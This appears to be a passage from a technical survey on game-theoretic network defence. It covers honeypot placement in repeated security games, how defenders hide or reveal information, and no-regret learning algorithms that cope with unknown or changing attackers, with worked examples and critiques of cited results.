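In theory, the payoff falls towards 2.5 as the game gets longer. For two or three rounds, the best plan is to use the secret only in the last round, when it is too late for the opponent to react. With four or five rounds, leaking a little earlier is slightly better.

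People couldn't hide the secret completely, and their opponents guessed the state more often than they should have been able to. Still, informed players did better than the control group at every game length. Only the two-round result differed from the theory at the 5 percent significance level. But these games were short, and an owner who leaks a little information every day for a year would presumably lose more.

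### New attackers and changing secrets

The result also applies to an owner who faces a different intruder each day. *Repeated Games with Lack of Information and SR players* shows that the informed player gets the same long-run payoff against a series of short-lived opponents as against one patient opponent, provided everyone can see all past actions. Intruders who don't share information with each other would learn less. If none of them knew the earlier placements, the owner could run the honeypot on the dummy every day and gain 1/2 a day.

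The owner can also make old information useless by changing the secret. Suppose the two servers swap roles each night with probability s, where s is at most 1/2. If the owner always runs the honeypot on the dummy, the attacker learns which server was real yesterday, but that server is the dummy today with probability s. The owner therefore gains s a day after the first day, which beats the 1/4 a day from ignoring the secret when s is above 1/4. At s = 1/2, the attacker learns nothing about today's roles from yesterday's placement, and the owner gains 1/2 every day. Swapping is worth up to 1/4 a day, before subtracting the cost of moving a database overnight.

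*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) studies games in which one player knows a secret that changes at random. Depending on what the opponent believes, the informed player may hide the secret or reveal information about it. Revealing information can steer the opponent away from beliefs at which hiding the secret would earn the informed player little.

### Computing the strategy in security games

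The owner may also be able to choose the secret. Conitzer and colleagues consider three identical locations, two identical treasures and one guard. In network terms, the owner puts two databases on three servers and can't move them later. Each day the owner places one honeypot, and the attacker gains 1 by attacking an unprotected server that holds a database.

If there is only one day, the owner should choose at random which two of the three servers hold databases, then toss a coin to decide which of those two the honeypot protects. The attacker picks a server with a database two times in three, and that server is unprotected half the time, so the attacker gains 1/3 on average. But if the owner repeats the coin toss every day, the attacker soon learns which server is empty, because the honeypot never appears there. The attacker then picks one of the other two and gains 1/2 on average.

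The best long-run strategy uses different odds for each server:

| Server | Chance of holding a database | Chance of honeypot each day | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| B | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.382 |
| C | 0.382 | 0 | 0.382 |

The owner places the honeypot with the same probabilities wherever the second database is, so the attacker learns nothing about the database's location by watching the honeypot. Let α be both the probability that the honeypot is on A and the probability that the second database is on B. The attacker's gain is then 1 − α from A or C and α² from B. Setting these equal gives α = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Keeping the location secret therefore raises the attacker's gain from 1/3 to about 0.382. A linear program with whole-number data has a rational value, but the value of this game is irrational, so no such program can solve it exactly.

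Conitzer and colleagues prove that any game of this kind is equivalent to a single round in which two teammates face the attacker. One teammate places the databases and the other places the defences, and they can't coordinate their random choices. How hard it is to find the value depends on what differs from one item to another:

| What differs | Difficulty when the owner places the databases |
|---|---|
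| Nothing, or only the databases | Polynomial time |
| Only the servers | Weakly NP-hard |
| Servers and databases | Strongly NP-hard |
| Databases and defences | Strongly NP-hard |
| Servers and defences | At least weakly NP-hard |
| Everything | Strongly NP-hard |

A weakly NP-hard problem can still be manageable if the numbers in it are small, whereas a strongly NP-hard problem stays hard even then. Conitzer and colleagues give an algorithm that is practical with small numbers for the case where only the servers differ. They leave open whether the case where both servers and defences differ is strongly NP-hard.

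The calculation is harder if the owner can't choose where the databases are. The attacker starts with a probability for each possible arrangement, and the owner has to decide how much to reveal, as in the dummy-server game. Finding the game's value is strongly NP-hard even if all the servers, databases and defences are identical. Unless P = NP, no approximation method has a running time that grows polynomially with both the size of the game and the accuracy required.

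## Can a defender who does not know the attacker learn a good defence?

Most of the calculations so far assume that the defender knows the payoff table. A network owner who does not know what intruders want can rely only on the record of past attacks. A learning rule turns that record into odds for the next day, and some learning rules have a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker does.

### What regret measures

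Suppose that over ten days in the two-server network, the attacker tries the database three times and the mail server seven times. The owner keeps moving the honeypot and loses 10 in total. The owner would have lost 7 by leaving the honeypot on the database, or 9 by leaving it on the mail server. The owner's regret is the actual loss minus the loss from the best fixed placement. Here the regret is 10 − 7 = 3, or 0.3 a day.

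In general, let u(x, a) be the defender's payoff from strategy x against attack a. The regret over T rounds is

R_T = max over x of [u(x, a₁) + … + u(x, a_T)] − [u(x₁, a₁) + … + u(x_T, a_T)],

where x_t and a_t are what the two sides did in round t. If the defender randomises, the second sum is an expected value. A no-regret algorithm is a learning rule for which R_T/T goes to zero as T grows, against any sequence of attacks. Hannan developed the first one in 1957, according to Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*.

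A defender can learn the best fixed placement for a honeypot, but cannot learn to match an owner who knew every attack in advance. That owner could move the honeypot each day and lose nothing. If the attacker tosses a coin to choose between two equal servers, no rule based on past attacks can catch more than half of the attacks on average. For this reason, *Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge* (Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings, 2016) compares its defender mainly with the best fixed strategy.

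### Why the rule has to be random

Suppose the owner follows the obvious rule of putting the honeypot on the server that has been attacked most often. If there are two servers, each worth 1, an attacker who knows the rule will hit the one without the honeypot every day, and the owner will lose 100 over 100 days. The attacks end up evenly split between the servers, so the owner would have lost only 50 by leaving the honeypot on either one, and the regret is 50.

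The same thing happens with any rule that doesn't randomise. An attacker who knows the rule can hit the open server every day, so the owner loses T over T days. The owner would have lost at most T/2 against the same attacks by keeping to the better of the two fixed placements.

Randomising the placement isn't enough if the attacker can see the odds and the owner chooses them predictably. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, give an example with two targets, where an attacker hits one target on some days and both on others. Only two defences are worth considering:

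| Defender's average payoff | One target attacked | Both targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| A: always cover target 2 | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| B: cover target 1 a third of the time, target 2 otherwise | 7/12 | 1/2 |

A is the better choice if double attacks are more than 10/3 times as common as single ones. The defender counts the attacks so far and chooses whichever defence would have done better against them. The attacker repeats a 13-day cycle, with single attacks on days 2, 6 and 10 and double attacks on the rest. The count tips towards A just before each single attack and back towards B just after it, so the defender picks the wrong defence every day from day 2 onwards.

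Sticking to either defence would have earned the defender 6.75 over the 13-day cycle. The defender who follows the counts earns at most 4.5, so the regret grows by at least 2.25 every cycle. The attacker can fix the whole sequence in advance, without reacting to what the defender does.

### A rule with no regret

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia describe a simple rule called polynomial weights. For the owner of a honeypot, it works like this:

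1. Give every possible placement a weight of 1.
2. Each day, draw a placement with probability proportional to its weight.
3. At the end of the day, work out what each placement would have lost, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiply its weight by 1 − ε × loss.

The number ε sets how quickly the rule reacts. With two equal servers and ε = 0.1, ten attacks in a row on the first server reduce the weight of placing the honeypot on the second from 1 to 0.35, so the honeypot is on the first server with probability 0.74. After 30 attacks in a row, the probability is 0.96. If the attacker alternates between the servers instead, the probability stays close to 0.5.

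The guarantee comes from tracking the total weight. Each day it shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε × (the owner's expected loss), so it becomes very small if the owner loses a lot. But it can't fall below the weight of the best placement, which stays high if that placement loses little. Comparing the two gives

owner's expected loss ≤ (1 + ε) × (loss of the best fixed placement) + (ln N)/ε,

where N is the number of placements. Setting ε = √(ln N / T) limits the regret to 2√(T ln N).

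In the four-server network from earlier, where the database is worth 10, this means the owner loses at most 1.23 a day more than with the best fixed placement over the first year, and at most 0.39 a day more over ten years. If the intruder tries the database every day, the owner loses at most 0.62 a day in the first year, compared with 4.71 for an owner who plays the equilibrium odds. However, this flexibility weakens the guarantee against a strong attacker, as the next calculation shows.

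### From low regret to equilibrium

Let V be the value of a zero-sum stage game, and let g(x, y) be the attacker's expected gain when the defender plays with odds x and the attacker with odds y. Over T rounds, let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the defender's and attacker's odds, G the attacker's average gain per round, and R_D and R_A the defender's and attacker's regrets.

By the definition of regret, the defender's average loss is within R_D/T of the loss from the best fixed strategy:

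G ≤ min over x of g(x, ȳ) + R_D/T.

The minimum on the right is what the attacker can guarantee by playing ȳ, and no strategy guarantees the attacker more than V. Therefore

G ≤ V + R_D/T.

In the long run, a no-regret defender loses at most V a round on average, without knowing anything about how the attacker chooses. For the owner of the four servers, the limit on the average daily loss over the first year is 4.71 + 1.23 = 5.94. An owner who knows the payoffs and expects a capable attacker would get a better guarantee by playing the equilibrium odds.

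Now suppose the attacker also has low regret. The same definition gives

G ≥ max over y of g(x̄, y) − R_A/T.

Putting the two inequalities for G together,

max over y of g(x̄, y) ≤ min over x of g(x, ȳ) + (R_D + R_A)/T ≤ V + (R_D + R_A)/T.

The left-hand side is what a best-responding attacker gains against x̄, so the exploitability of x̄ is at most (R_D + R_A)/T. The first inequality also means that neither side can gain more than (R_D + R_A)/T by switching away from x̄ or ȳ. If each side's regret per round goes to zero, the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

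An owner who knows the payoffs can therefore also compute equilibrium odds by simulating two learners and averaging their play. When both learners use polynomial weights in the four-server game, exploitability falls below 0.47 after 10,000 simulated rounds and below 0.047 after a million. A linear program would solve a game this small exactly and almost instantly, but simulation can be useful when the payoff table is too large for a linear program.

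The result applies only to averages. The odds on any given day can keep cycling even while the averages settle, as the defender moves the honeypot towards the attacks and the attacker moves away from the honeypot.

### Learning only from the honeypots

To use polynomial weights, the owner has to know what every placement would have lost, and so has to find out where each attack went. Xu and colleagues instead assume a defender who doesn't know the payoffs and sees only what happens at the targets it covers. The defender can cover k of the n targets, and the attacker can hit up to m at once. The attacker can behave in any way, but can't see the current placement before acting.

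Covering a target that is attacked raises the defender's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1, which Xu and colleagues call the reward. The rest of the payoff depends only on the attacks, so it is the same for every placement and cancels out of the regret. The defender can therefore consider only the rewards when choosing placements.

The algorithm is called FPL-UE, short for "Follow the Perturbed Leader with Uniform Exploration". It keeps an estimate of the total reward that each target has offered so far, starting from zero. Each round has four steps:

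1. **Perturb.** Add random noise to every target's estimate, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/η.
2. **Choose.** Cover the k targets with the highest totals, or the best set that any scheduling constraints allow.
3. **Explore.** With a small probability γ, ignore the first two steps and choose at random from a list of n placements, where the first covers target 1, the second covers target 2, and so on.
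4. **Re-estimate.** For each covered target, divide the observed reward by the probability p that the algorithm would cover it, and add the result to the estimate.

The division corrects for the days when the defender wasn't observing a target. If the target offers a reward of 0.6 every day but is covered only one day in ten, the algorithm adds 0.6/0.1 = 6 on the covered days and nothing on the others, which averages 0.6 a day.

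There is no simple formula for p, so the algorithm estimates 1/p by simulation. It repeats the first three steps with fresh random numbers until they select the target, and uses the number of tries, which averages 1/p, as the estimate. It stops after M tries so that the simulation always ends. Exploration ensures that p is never below γ/n. Without exploration, p could be close to zero for some targets, which would make the estimates of their rewards very erratic.

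### How fast does it learn?

Xu and colleagues bound the regret by

R_T ≤ γmT + 2Tk·e^(−Mγ/n) + k(ln n + 1)/η + ηmT·min(m, k).

The first term is the regret from exploring, and the second is the error from stopping the simulation after M tries. The last two terms depend on the noise. More noise (a smaller η) leads the defender to pick worse targets, but with less noise, a single new observation can change the placement too much. With the best settings, the regret grows in proportion to √(kmT·min(m, k)·ln n).

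These are the values of the full bound for 100 targets and 10 resources, the size that Xu and colleagues simulated:

| Simultaneous attacks | Largest possible regret per round | Guaranteed limit after 1,000 rounds | Rounds until the limit falls to a tenth of the largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 32,900 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.6 | 26,900 |
| 15 | 10 | 6.2 | 38,300 |

With one round a day and one attack at a time, the last column comes to 90 years. After the first year, the limit is 0.95 out of a possible 1, so it rules out almost nothing.

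The printed proof also has a gap. One step assumes that the estimated rewards in a round add up to at most m, but the paper shows this only for the true rewards. In the example above, a single estimate of 6 exceeds the limit when m = 1. The bound may still hold, but this proof doesn't establish it.

The simulations are more encouraging. They lasted 1,000 rounds, with payoffs drawn at random, and used five kinds of attacker:

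- a uniform attacker, who chooses targets at random;
- an adversarial one, who plays the mixed strategy that minimises the defender's guaranteed payoff;
- a Stackelberg one, who always makes the same attack, the best response to the defender's optimal commitment;
- a best-responding one, who knows the payoffs and responds to how often the defender has covered each target so far;
- a quantal-response one, who responds to the same record but sometimes makes mistakes, with worse choices being less likely.

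The regret per round fell against all five attackers. The Stackelberg and best-responding attackers were the hardest for FPL-UE, and an earlier version of the algorithm without the exploration step failed to converge against them. A Stackelberg attacker never moves, so the best fixed placement would have caught them from the first day, and every early mistake counts as regret. With 15 simultaneous attacks, the final regret against these two attackers was still about 1.2 per round, far below the guaranteed limit of 6.2.

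Xu and colleagues also tested a defender who knew the attacker's payoffs and fitted a model of human behaviour to all past attacks. This defender did slightly better than FPL-UE against the uniform and quantal-response attackers, and slightly worse against the best-responding attacker. Each published graph shows a single randomly generated game. They report that the general trend was almost the same in other games, but give no averages.

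FPL-UE has a weak performance guarantee. With k resources, n targets and T rounds, it earns at least k/n of the reward of a defender who knows every attack in advance, minus a term that grows with √T. For 10 resources and 100 targets, that fraction is 10 percent, which a defender could get by covering targets uniformly at random without learning anything.

Second, when both sides use FPL-UE in a zero-sum game, the paper says that they reach an approximate equilibrium of the whole repeated game. The allowed error is

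(n − k)/n × mT + 3√(kmT·min(m, k)·ln n),

and the first term is 0.9mT in the simulated setting. No change of strategy could alter either side's total payoff by more than mT, so this permits almost any behaviour. With one attack at a time, the error exceeds mT until about 41,000 rounds have passed. The error is so large because the definition lets each side switch to a strategy that anticipates the other's every move. The earlier argument about average strategies compares them only with fixed strategies of the single round, and its error shrinks to zero.

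### When attackers see the odds

FPL-UE relies on both sides choosing at the same time. If attackers see the defender's coverage probabilities first, a small change in those probabilities can send them to a different target and abruptly change the defender's payoff. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) shows how a defender can learn in this situation. The defender knows the k attacker types and their payoffs, but not which type will come each day, and an adversary chooses the sequence.

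For example, take the two-server network with the thief, who values the database at 3 and the mail server at 1, and the spy, who values them at 1 and 3. Suppose the owner loses 3 if anyone steals the database and 1 if anyone gets into the mail server. Let x be the database's coverage. The thief attacks the database when x is below 3/4, and the spy attacks it when x is below 1/4. This splits the possible odds into three regions:

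- Below 1/4, both attack the database.
- Between 1/4 and 3/4, the thief attacks the database and the spy attacks the mail server.
- Above 3/4, both attack the mail server.

Within a region nobody changes target, so the owner's average loss is a linear function of x and is lowest at one end. Whatever mix of thieves and spies comes along, the best fixed odds are therefore at one of four points:

| Coverage of the database | Owner's loss to a thief | Owner's loss to a spy |
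|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Just above 1/4 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best choice is just above 1/4 if more than three-quarters of the attackers are spies, and 3/4 otherwise. An owner who doesn't know the proportion can treat the four rows as four actions and run polynomial weights on them. After each attack, the owner learns whether the attacker was a thief or a spy, and can look up the loss each row would have given.

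In this procedure the owner draws a set of odds at random, and the attacker then sees them. The owner's average loss can differ from the loss from playing the average of the odds. If the owner tosses a coin each day to choose coverage of 0 or 1, the average loss is 2 to either attacker. With constant coverage of 1/2, the owner would lose 1.5 to a thief and 0.5 to a spy.

With more targets, the regions become many-sided shapes, and the candidates are their corners. The number of corners can grow exponentially, but the regret of polynomial weights depends only on its logarithm. If the defender learns the attacker's type after every round, which Balcan and colleagues call full information, the regret is at most of order

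√(T n² k ln(nk)).

### Avoiding the list of corners

Storing every corner soon becomes impractical. *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026) gives an upper bound of order (n + k(n − 1))^(n−1) on the number of corners in one region. With six targets and six types, this expression is about 60 million.

Their algorithm stores only how often each type has appeared. Each round, it adds a little random noise to these frequencies, and a solver finds the best odds against the noisy frequencies. The noise in round t is proportional to 1/√t, so it shrinks over time. Suppose 26 of the first 100 attackers were thieves. Without noise, the owner would choose coverage of 3/4, but with the amount used in the paper's simulations, the owner chooses 1/4 about 9 percent of the time. An attacker who knows the record therefore can't be sure which coverage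 the owner will choose.

The regret still grows only with √T. In simulated games with six targets and six types, the algorithm had lower regret than Balcan and colleagues' method, but it did slightly worse in a two-target game designed to mislead defenders who follow past frequencies. With 45 targets and 45 types, it took about 600 seconds to run, which is acceptable for an owner who moves a honeypot once a day.

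The solver can still take exponential time in the worst case, and some of this difficulty may be unavoidable. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Learning in Auctions*, prove a general result: if it is hard even to approximate the best fixed strategy for a known list of past rounds, then no fast no-regret algorithm exists, under a standard assumption about computational hardness.

### What if the defender sees only the target?

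After an attack, the owner may know which server the intruder hit but not who the intruder was. In the thief and spy example, the choice of server identifies the intruder's type when coverage is between 1/4 and 3/4, because the two types then attack different servers. Above 3/4, both attack the mail server, so the owner learns nothing about the intruder's type. The owner therefore sometimes has to set coverage at a level that helps identify the intruder.

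Balcan and colleagues divide the T rounds into blocks and set aside a few random rounds in each block for exploration. Trying every corner would take too long. Instead, the defender uses k test strategies and checks after each one whether the attacker hit a particular target. The results give unbiased estimates of how common certain groups of types are, and from these the defender can estimate what every corner would have earned. The full-information algorithm then uses the estimates as if they were real observations. The regret is at most of order

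T^(2/3) × nk × (ln(nk))^(1/3).

The higher power of T makes a large difference. With four targets and two types, and ignoring the unspecified constants in both formulas, the limit on regret falls to 0.1 per round after about 6,700 rounds if the defender has full information, and after about a million if the defender sees only the target.

Later algorithms have reduced the gap. Chen and colleagues achieve regret proportional to √T when the defender sees only the number of attacks on each target, even if several attackers act at once and the number of targets they hit varies. Their algorithm learns about every corner from every round, so it doesn't have to wait for the end of a block. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on √T in general, even with full information. So if the defender knows the possible attacker types, not seeing who attacked affects the constants in the regret but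 not how it grows with time.

The 2015 algorithm for this kind of feedback and the new one both assume that the sequence of attackers is fixed before the game starts. They therefore don't address an attacker who chooses a move to mislead the defender in future rounds, which a later section covers.

### When the types are unknown

Requiring the defender to list every attacker type in advance is demanding, because a defender who could write down the preferences of every possible attacker would already know most of what matters. Balcan and colleagues show that this requirement can't simply be dropped, even if the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack.

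The example has three targets and one resource. The defender loses 1 if target 1 or 3 is attacked, and nothing if target 2 is attacked. The defender covers target 1 with probability p and target 3 otherwise. Each attacker type attacks target 2 only if p is within a certain interval. A coin toss decides whether the first attacker's interval is the lower or upper half of the range from 0 to 1. Another coin toss picks one half of that interval for the second attacker, and so on.

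The defender knows all the earlier intervals but has to guess which half comes next, and is wrong half the time, so the expected loss after T rounds is T/2. Some strategy p always lies in every interval used so far, and a defender who had played it from the start would have lost nothing. The regret is therefore at least T/2. The construction needs about two million possible types for 20 rounds.

A single unknown attacker is much easier to learn about. If only the thief attacks the two-server network, the owner can set coverage to 1/2, see an attack on the database, and conclude that the switching point is higher. Halving the remaining range each day locates it to within a thousandth in ten days. Blum and colleagues describe a method for larger networks that starts by protecting only targets that have already been attacked. If the attacker then hits a new target, the defender adds it to the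 calculation; otherwise, the remaining targets don't need protection.

The number of observations this takes grows only polynomially with the number of targets, n, but is still large. One step alone needs about n^4.5 observations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, or around 32,000 for ten targets.

When several unknown types are mixed together, even that is no longer possible. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each round's type is drawn from a fixed probability distribution, which is easier for the defender than types chosen by an adversary. The defender knows neither the distribution nor the types' payoffs, and sees only the attacker's action. Let L be the number of bits needed to write down a payoff. For any learning algorithm, there is a game with a small, fixed number of actions and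 types in which the regret is of order 2^(2L) after order 2^(2L) rounds.

The proof places one narrow region of good odds in one of about 2^(2L) possible locations. All the types choose the action that benefits the defender only when the odds are inside that region. The defender sees exactly the same responses everywhere else, so in the worst case it has to search the locations one by one. With 32-bit payoffs there are about 2^64 locations. Even with 8-bit payoffs there would be 65,536, which would take about 180 years to search at one attempt a day.

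Bollini and colleagues say this shows that no-regret learning is unattainable when the defender sees only the action. But if payoffs have a fixed precision, a defender with unlimited time could search everywhere and eventually find the region. The theorem rules out any guarantee that takes effect within a reasonable time.

If the defender also learns the attacker's type after each round, the defender can again achieve regret proportional to √T, even without knowing the payoffs at the start. In each stage, the algorithm estimates how common each type is, works out how the common ones respond to different odds, and discards the odds that are clearly worse than the best. It then halves its margin of error and repeats the process with the remaining odds. The same types keep coming back, unlike in the three-target example, so what the defender learns about one of them stays useful. But the owner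 of a honeypot would have to identify the intruder after every attack, including attacks that never touched the honeypot.

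## What guarantees survive when the threats change?

The learning defenders in the previous section may know little about their attackers, but the servers, their values and the available attacks stay the same. On a real network, the data on a server becomes more or less valuable, intruders acquire new exploits, more attackers join the first, and machines are added or removed. Different guarantees survive each change, and some are weak.

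### When payoffs drift

Suppose the owner computes equilibrium odds x* for a zero-sum table g with value V, and the payoffs then change. Call the new table g′ and its value V′, and suppose no payoff has moved by more than d. If the owner keeps using x*, the attacker's expected gain from any attack has risen by at most d, so

max over y of g′(x*, y) ≤ V + d.

The value of the game can't have fallen by more than d either. The equilibrium odds for the new table hold the attacker to V′ there, and so to at most V′ + d in the old table. But no odds hold the attacker below V in the old table, so V ≤ V′ + d. Combining the two inequalities gives

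max over y of g′(x*, y) ≤ V′ + 2d.

With the outdated odds, the owner therefore loses at most 2d more per round than at the new equilibrium, even if the attacker knows all about the change and the owner hasn't noticed it.

No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose there is only one possible attack, two placements work equally well against it, and the owner always uses the first. If the first placement then gets worse by d and the second gets better by d, the owner loses exactly 2d more than necessary. When the attacker's payoffs only rise, the extra loss is at most d, because the game's new value can't be lower than the old one.

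In the four-server network, suppose someone copies customer records onto the test server and its value rises from 2 to 6.

| Server | New value | Old coverage | New coverage | Attacker's gain against old odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 10 | 0.529 | 0.489 | 4.71 |
| File server | 8 | 0.412 | 0.362 | 4.71 |
| Mail server | 5 | 0.059 | 0 | 4.71 |
| Test server | 6 | 0 | 0.149 | 6 |

An owner who misses the change and keeps the old odds loses 6 a round, 0.89 more than the 5.11 lost at the new equilibrium. With d = 4, the general bound would have allowed an extra loss of up to 8. The mail server no longer needs coverage because it is now worth less than the value of the game.

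| Test server's value | Old odds concede | New equilibrium concedes | Extra loss | 2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.71 | 4.71 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.80 | 0.20 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.11 | 0.89 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 5.71 | 2.29 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.15 | 3.85 | 16 |

The old odds stay optimal until the test server is worth more than 4.71. If the owner keeps them above that value, an attacker who best-responds goes to the test server every day and never touches the honeypot. Before the change, the honeypot caught the equilibrium attacker on 27 percent of days, so ten days without an alert had about a 4 percent chance. A lack of alerts may be the owner's only sign that the odds are out of date, although it could also mean that the attacker has given up.

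An owner who can revalue the servers every evening can apply the bound day by day. Let V_t be the value of the game on day t, and d_t the largest change in any payoff since the day before. Playing yesterday's equilibrium loses at most V_t + 2d_t today, so the total loss over T days is at most

(V₁ + … + V_T) + 2(d₂ + … + d_T),

if the owner starts with the right table. This holds against any attacker.

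*No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studies a harder case, in which the table can change every round and neither side sees it. Each side learns only what its own actions would have earned. The paper's algorithm keeps the defender's ordinary regret to about √T however the table changes and whatever the attacker does. The paper also bounds the gap between the players' actual payoffs and the sum of the daily values, but only if the attacker follows the matching algorithm, which a network owner can't count on.

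That second bound depends on how much the game changes. Zhang and colleagues measure this by how far the equilibrium strategies move, how much the table changes between rounds, and how far it strays from its average. The same change can be large by one measure and small by another. For example, doubling the value of every server changes the whole table but not the equilibrium odds. A tiny change to the table can also reverse the choice between two placements that were almost equally good.

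### Low regret can hide a bad defence

Ordinary regret compares the defender's performance with that of the best fixed strategy. When the threat changes, every fixed strategy may perform badly, so matching the best one is a weak guarantee.

Suppose an attacker hits server A every day for 100 days and then server B every day for 100 days, and each server is worth 1. The owner uses polynomial weights with ε = 0.06, about the recommended setting for 200 days. The owner soon places the honeypot mostly on A and loses about 11 in the first 100 days. When the attacker moves to B, the honeypot mostly stays on A because of the long record of attacks there, and the owner loses about 89 in the second 100 days. Either fixed placement would have lost 100, so the owner's total loss of 100.5 gives a regret of only 0.5, even though the honeypot was usually on the wrong server for most of the second 100 days.

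*Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same problem. A player picks a number between −2 and 2, and the best choice is 1 in the first half of the game and −1 in the second. A learner who always picks the number that would have done best so far has regret that grows only with the logarithm of T, but finishes at 0, halfway between the current best choice and the outdated one.

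Liu and colleagues propose giving old rounds less weight. They measure the payoff gap between each round's strategies and that round's equilibrium, and multiply the gap from s rounds ago by ρˢ. With ρ = 0.9, a gap from 20 rounds ago counts 12 percent as much as the same gap today. They prove that this weighted regret goes to zero if both sides use a gradient-based learning rule and the equilibrium moves less and less from one round to the next. The proof requires payoffs that curve as either side changes its strategy. The theorem doesn't apply to a honeypot table, because expected payoffs there are linear in each side's probabilities.

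A badly chosen benchmark can also make good play look bad. Some earlier work added up the payoff tables from all the rounds and compared the players' total payoff with the value of the combined table. Zhang and colleagues describe a game of T rounds whose value is 0 in each round of the first half and 1 in each round of the second, while the combined table has a value of 0. Two players who play the correct equilibrium in every round finish T/2 away from that benchmark.

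### A benchmark that moves

Dynamic regret compares the defender with someone who makes the best choice in every round. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, give a precise account of when it can be kept low. A learner has K options and sees only the reward of the one it picks. Let μ_t(k) be the average reward of option k in round t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let k_t be the learner's choice. The dynamic regret is

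D_T = [max over k of μ₁(k) + … + max over k of μ_T(k)] − expected value of [μ₁(k₁) + … + μ_T(k_T)].

In the two-server example, the moving benchmark catches every attack, so the owner's dynamic regret is 100.5 instead of 0.5.

If the rewards can change without limit, no learner can keep up. Besbes and colleagues therefore set a budget B for the total change. In each round they take the largest change in any option's average reward, and these changes may add up to at most B over the whole game. Their theorem says that for K ≥ 2 and B between 1/K and T/K, every learning rule has, for some sequence of rewards within the budget,

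D_T ≥ C × (KB)^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on K, B or T. To prove it, they divide the game into blocks and make one randomly chosen option slightly better than the rest in each block. The advantage is so small that the learner can't reliably identify the better option before the next block begins.

A simple method comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. It runs an ordinary no-regret algorithm, forgets everything after Δ rounds, and starts again. Ignoring constants and logarithms, two costs determine the best Δ:

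- Each restart means learning from scratch. The regret in one block is about √(KΔ), and there are T/Δ blocks, for a total of T√(K/Δ).
- The best option at the start of a block may become outdated. By the same argument as for the 2d bound, it falls behind the current best by at most twice the change since the block began. Over the whole game this adds at most 2ΔB.

The two losses are of the same order when Δ is about K^(1/3) × (T/B)^(2/3), and their sum then matches the theorem's lower bound. An owner with four servers and a total change of 1 over a year would restart about every 81 days.

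Dividing the bound by T gives a bound on regret per round of order (KB/T)^(1/3), which depends on the rate of change, B/T. If threats keep changing at the same rate, this bound is as high after ten years as after one. Halving it would require threats to change at one-eighth the rate.

In the two-server example, if the owner restarts polynomial weights every 50 days, with ε adjusted for the shorter period, the total loss falls from 100.5 to about 23. This result depends on the attacker switching servers on the same day as a restart. If the switch came halfway between restarts, the total would be about 43.

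*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) studies three ways to forget old observations. A learner can restart periodically, use only the observations in a sliding window, or gradually reduce the weight of older ones. All three methods achieve the best possible order of regret when the total change is limited.

Changes in the attacker's behaviour count towards the budget, which is a problem for security. In the two-server example, the servers stayed the same, and the attacker used a budget of 1 by switching targets once. An attacker who alternates between the servers every day uses almost T, and the theorem then allows regret that grows in proportion to T. The guarantee is therefore useful against threats that drift or occasionally jump, but not against an attacker who moves around to avoid the honeypot.

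### When new exploits appear

A new exploit adds a column to the payoff table. This can't reduce the value of the game, because the attacker can ignore the exploit. If the defender keeps the old odds, the attacker can now gain the larger of V and the exploit's payoff against those odds. The 2d bound doesn't limit that payoff, because there is no earlier payoff to compare it with.

Some ordinary regret guarantees survive when the threats change. Polynomial weights doesn't use a list of possible attacks, only the loss each placement would have had in each past round. An exploit that first appears on day 200 doesn't affect its guarantee, provided the losses stay within the range the owner allowed for. But the guarantee only compares the algorithm's losses with those of the best fixed placement, which may be a poor defence against both the old exploits and the new one.

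In *Adapting with Honeypot Configurations to Detect Evolving Exploits*, Gutierrez and Kiekintveld (2017) model this kind of change as a repeated game. In each round, the defender chooses which honeypot configurations to deploy, and the attacker chooses an exploit. An exploit works only on systems with certain features, such as a particular operating system and an open port, so a honeypot without those features can't detect it. The defender knows the features of each configuration but not which exploits would work on it.

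The defender receives a payoff for detecting an exploit and a loss for missing one, both proportional to the exploit's current value and to the total value of the real systems it could affect. An exploit is most valuable while only its discoverer knows about it, and it loses value as patches spread. The attacker may gain new exploits at the end of each round.

The experiments compared seven defenders. Three did not learn: one chose configurations uniformly at random, one used fixed random odds, and one always used the same configuration. Two used standard learning rules, UCB and EXP3. UCB adds a bonus for rarely tried options to each option's average payoff so far, then picks the option with the highest total. EXP3 randomises, gives more weight to options that have done well, and corrects for the defender seeing only the outcome of the option it chose. The last two defenders used versions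 of UCB and EXP3 that, after detecting an exploit, also updated their estimates for every other configuration that would have caught it.

Gutierrez and Kiekintveld measured regret against the best configuration in each round, a form of dynamic regret. UCB and EXP3 beat the defenders that didn't learn. The extended versions did better still, and extended UCB did best.

This evidence comes only from simulation, and no theorem accompanies it. The simulated attacker was modelled on fictitious play, so it responded to the defender's record over the whole game and probably changed its behaviour slowly. UCB doesn't randomise, so its success here doesn't show that it would be safe against an attacker who knew the rule.

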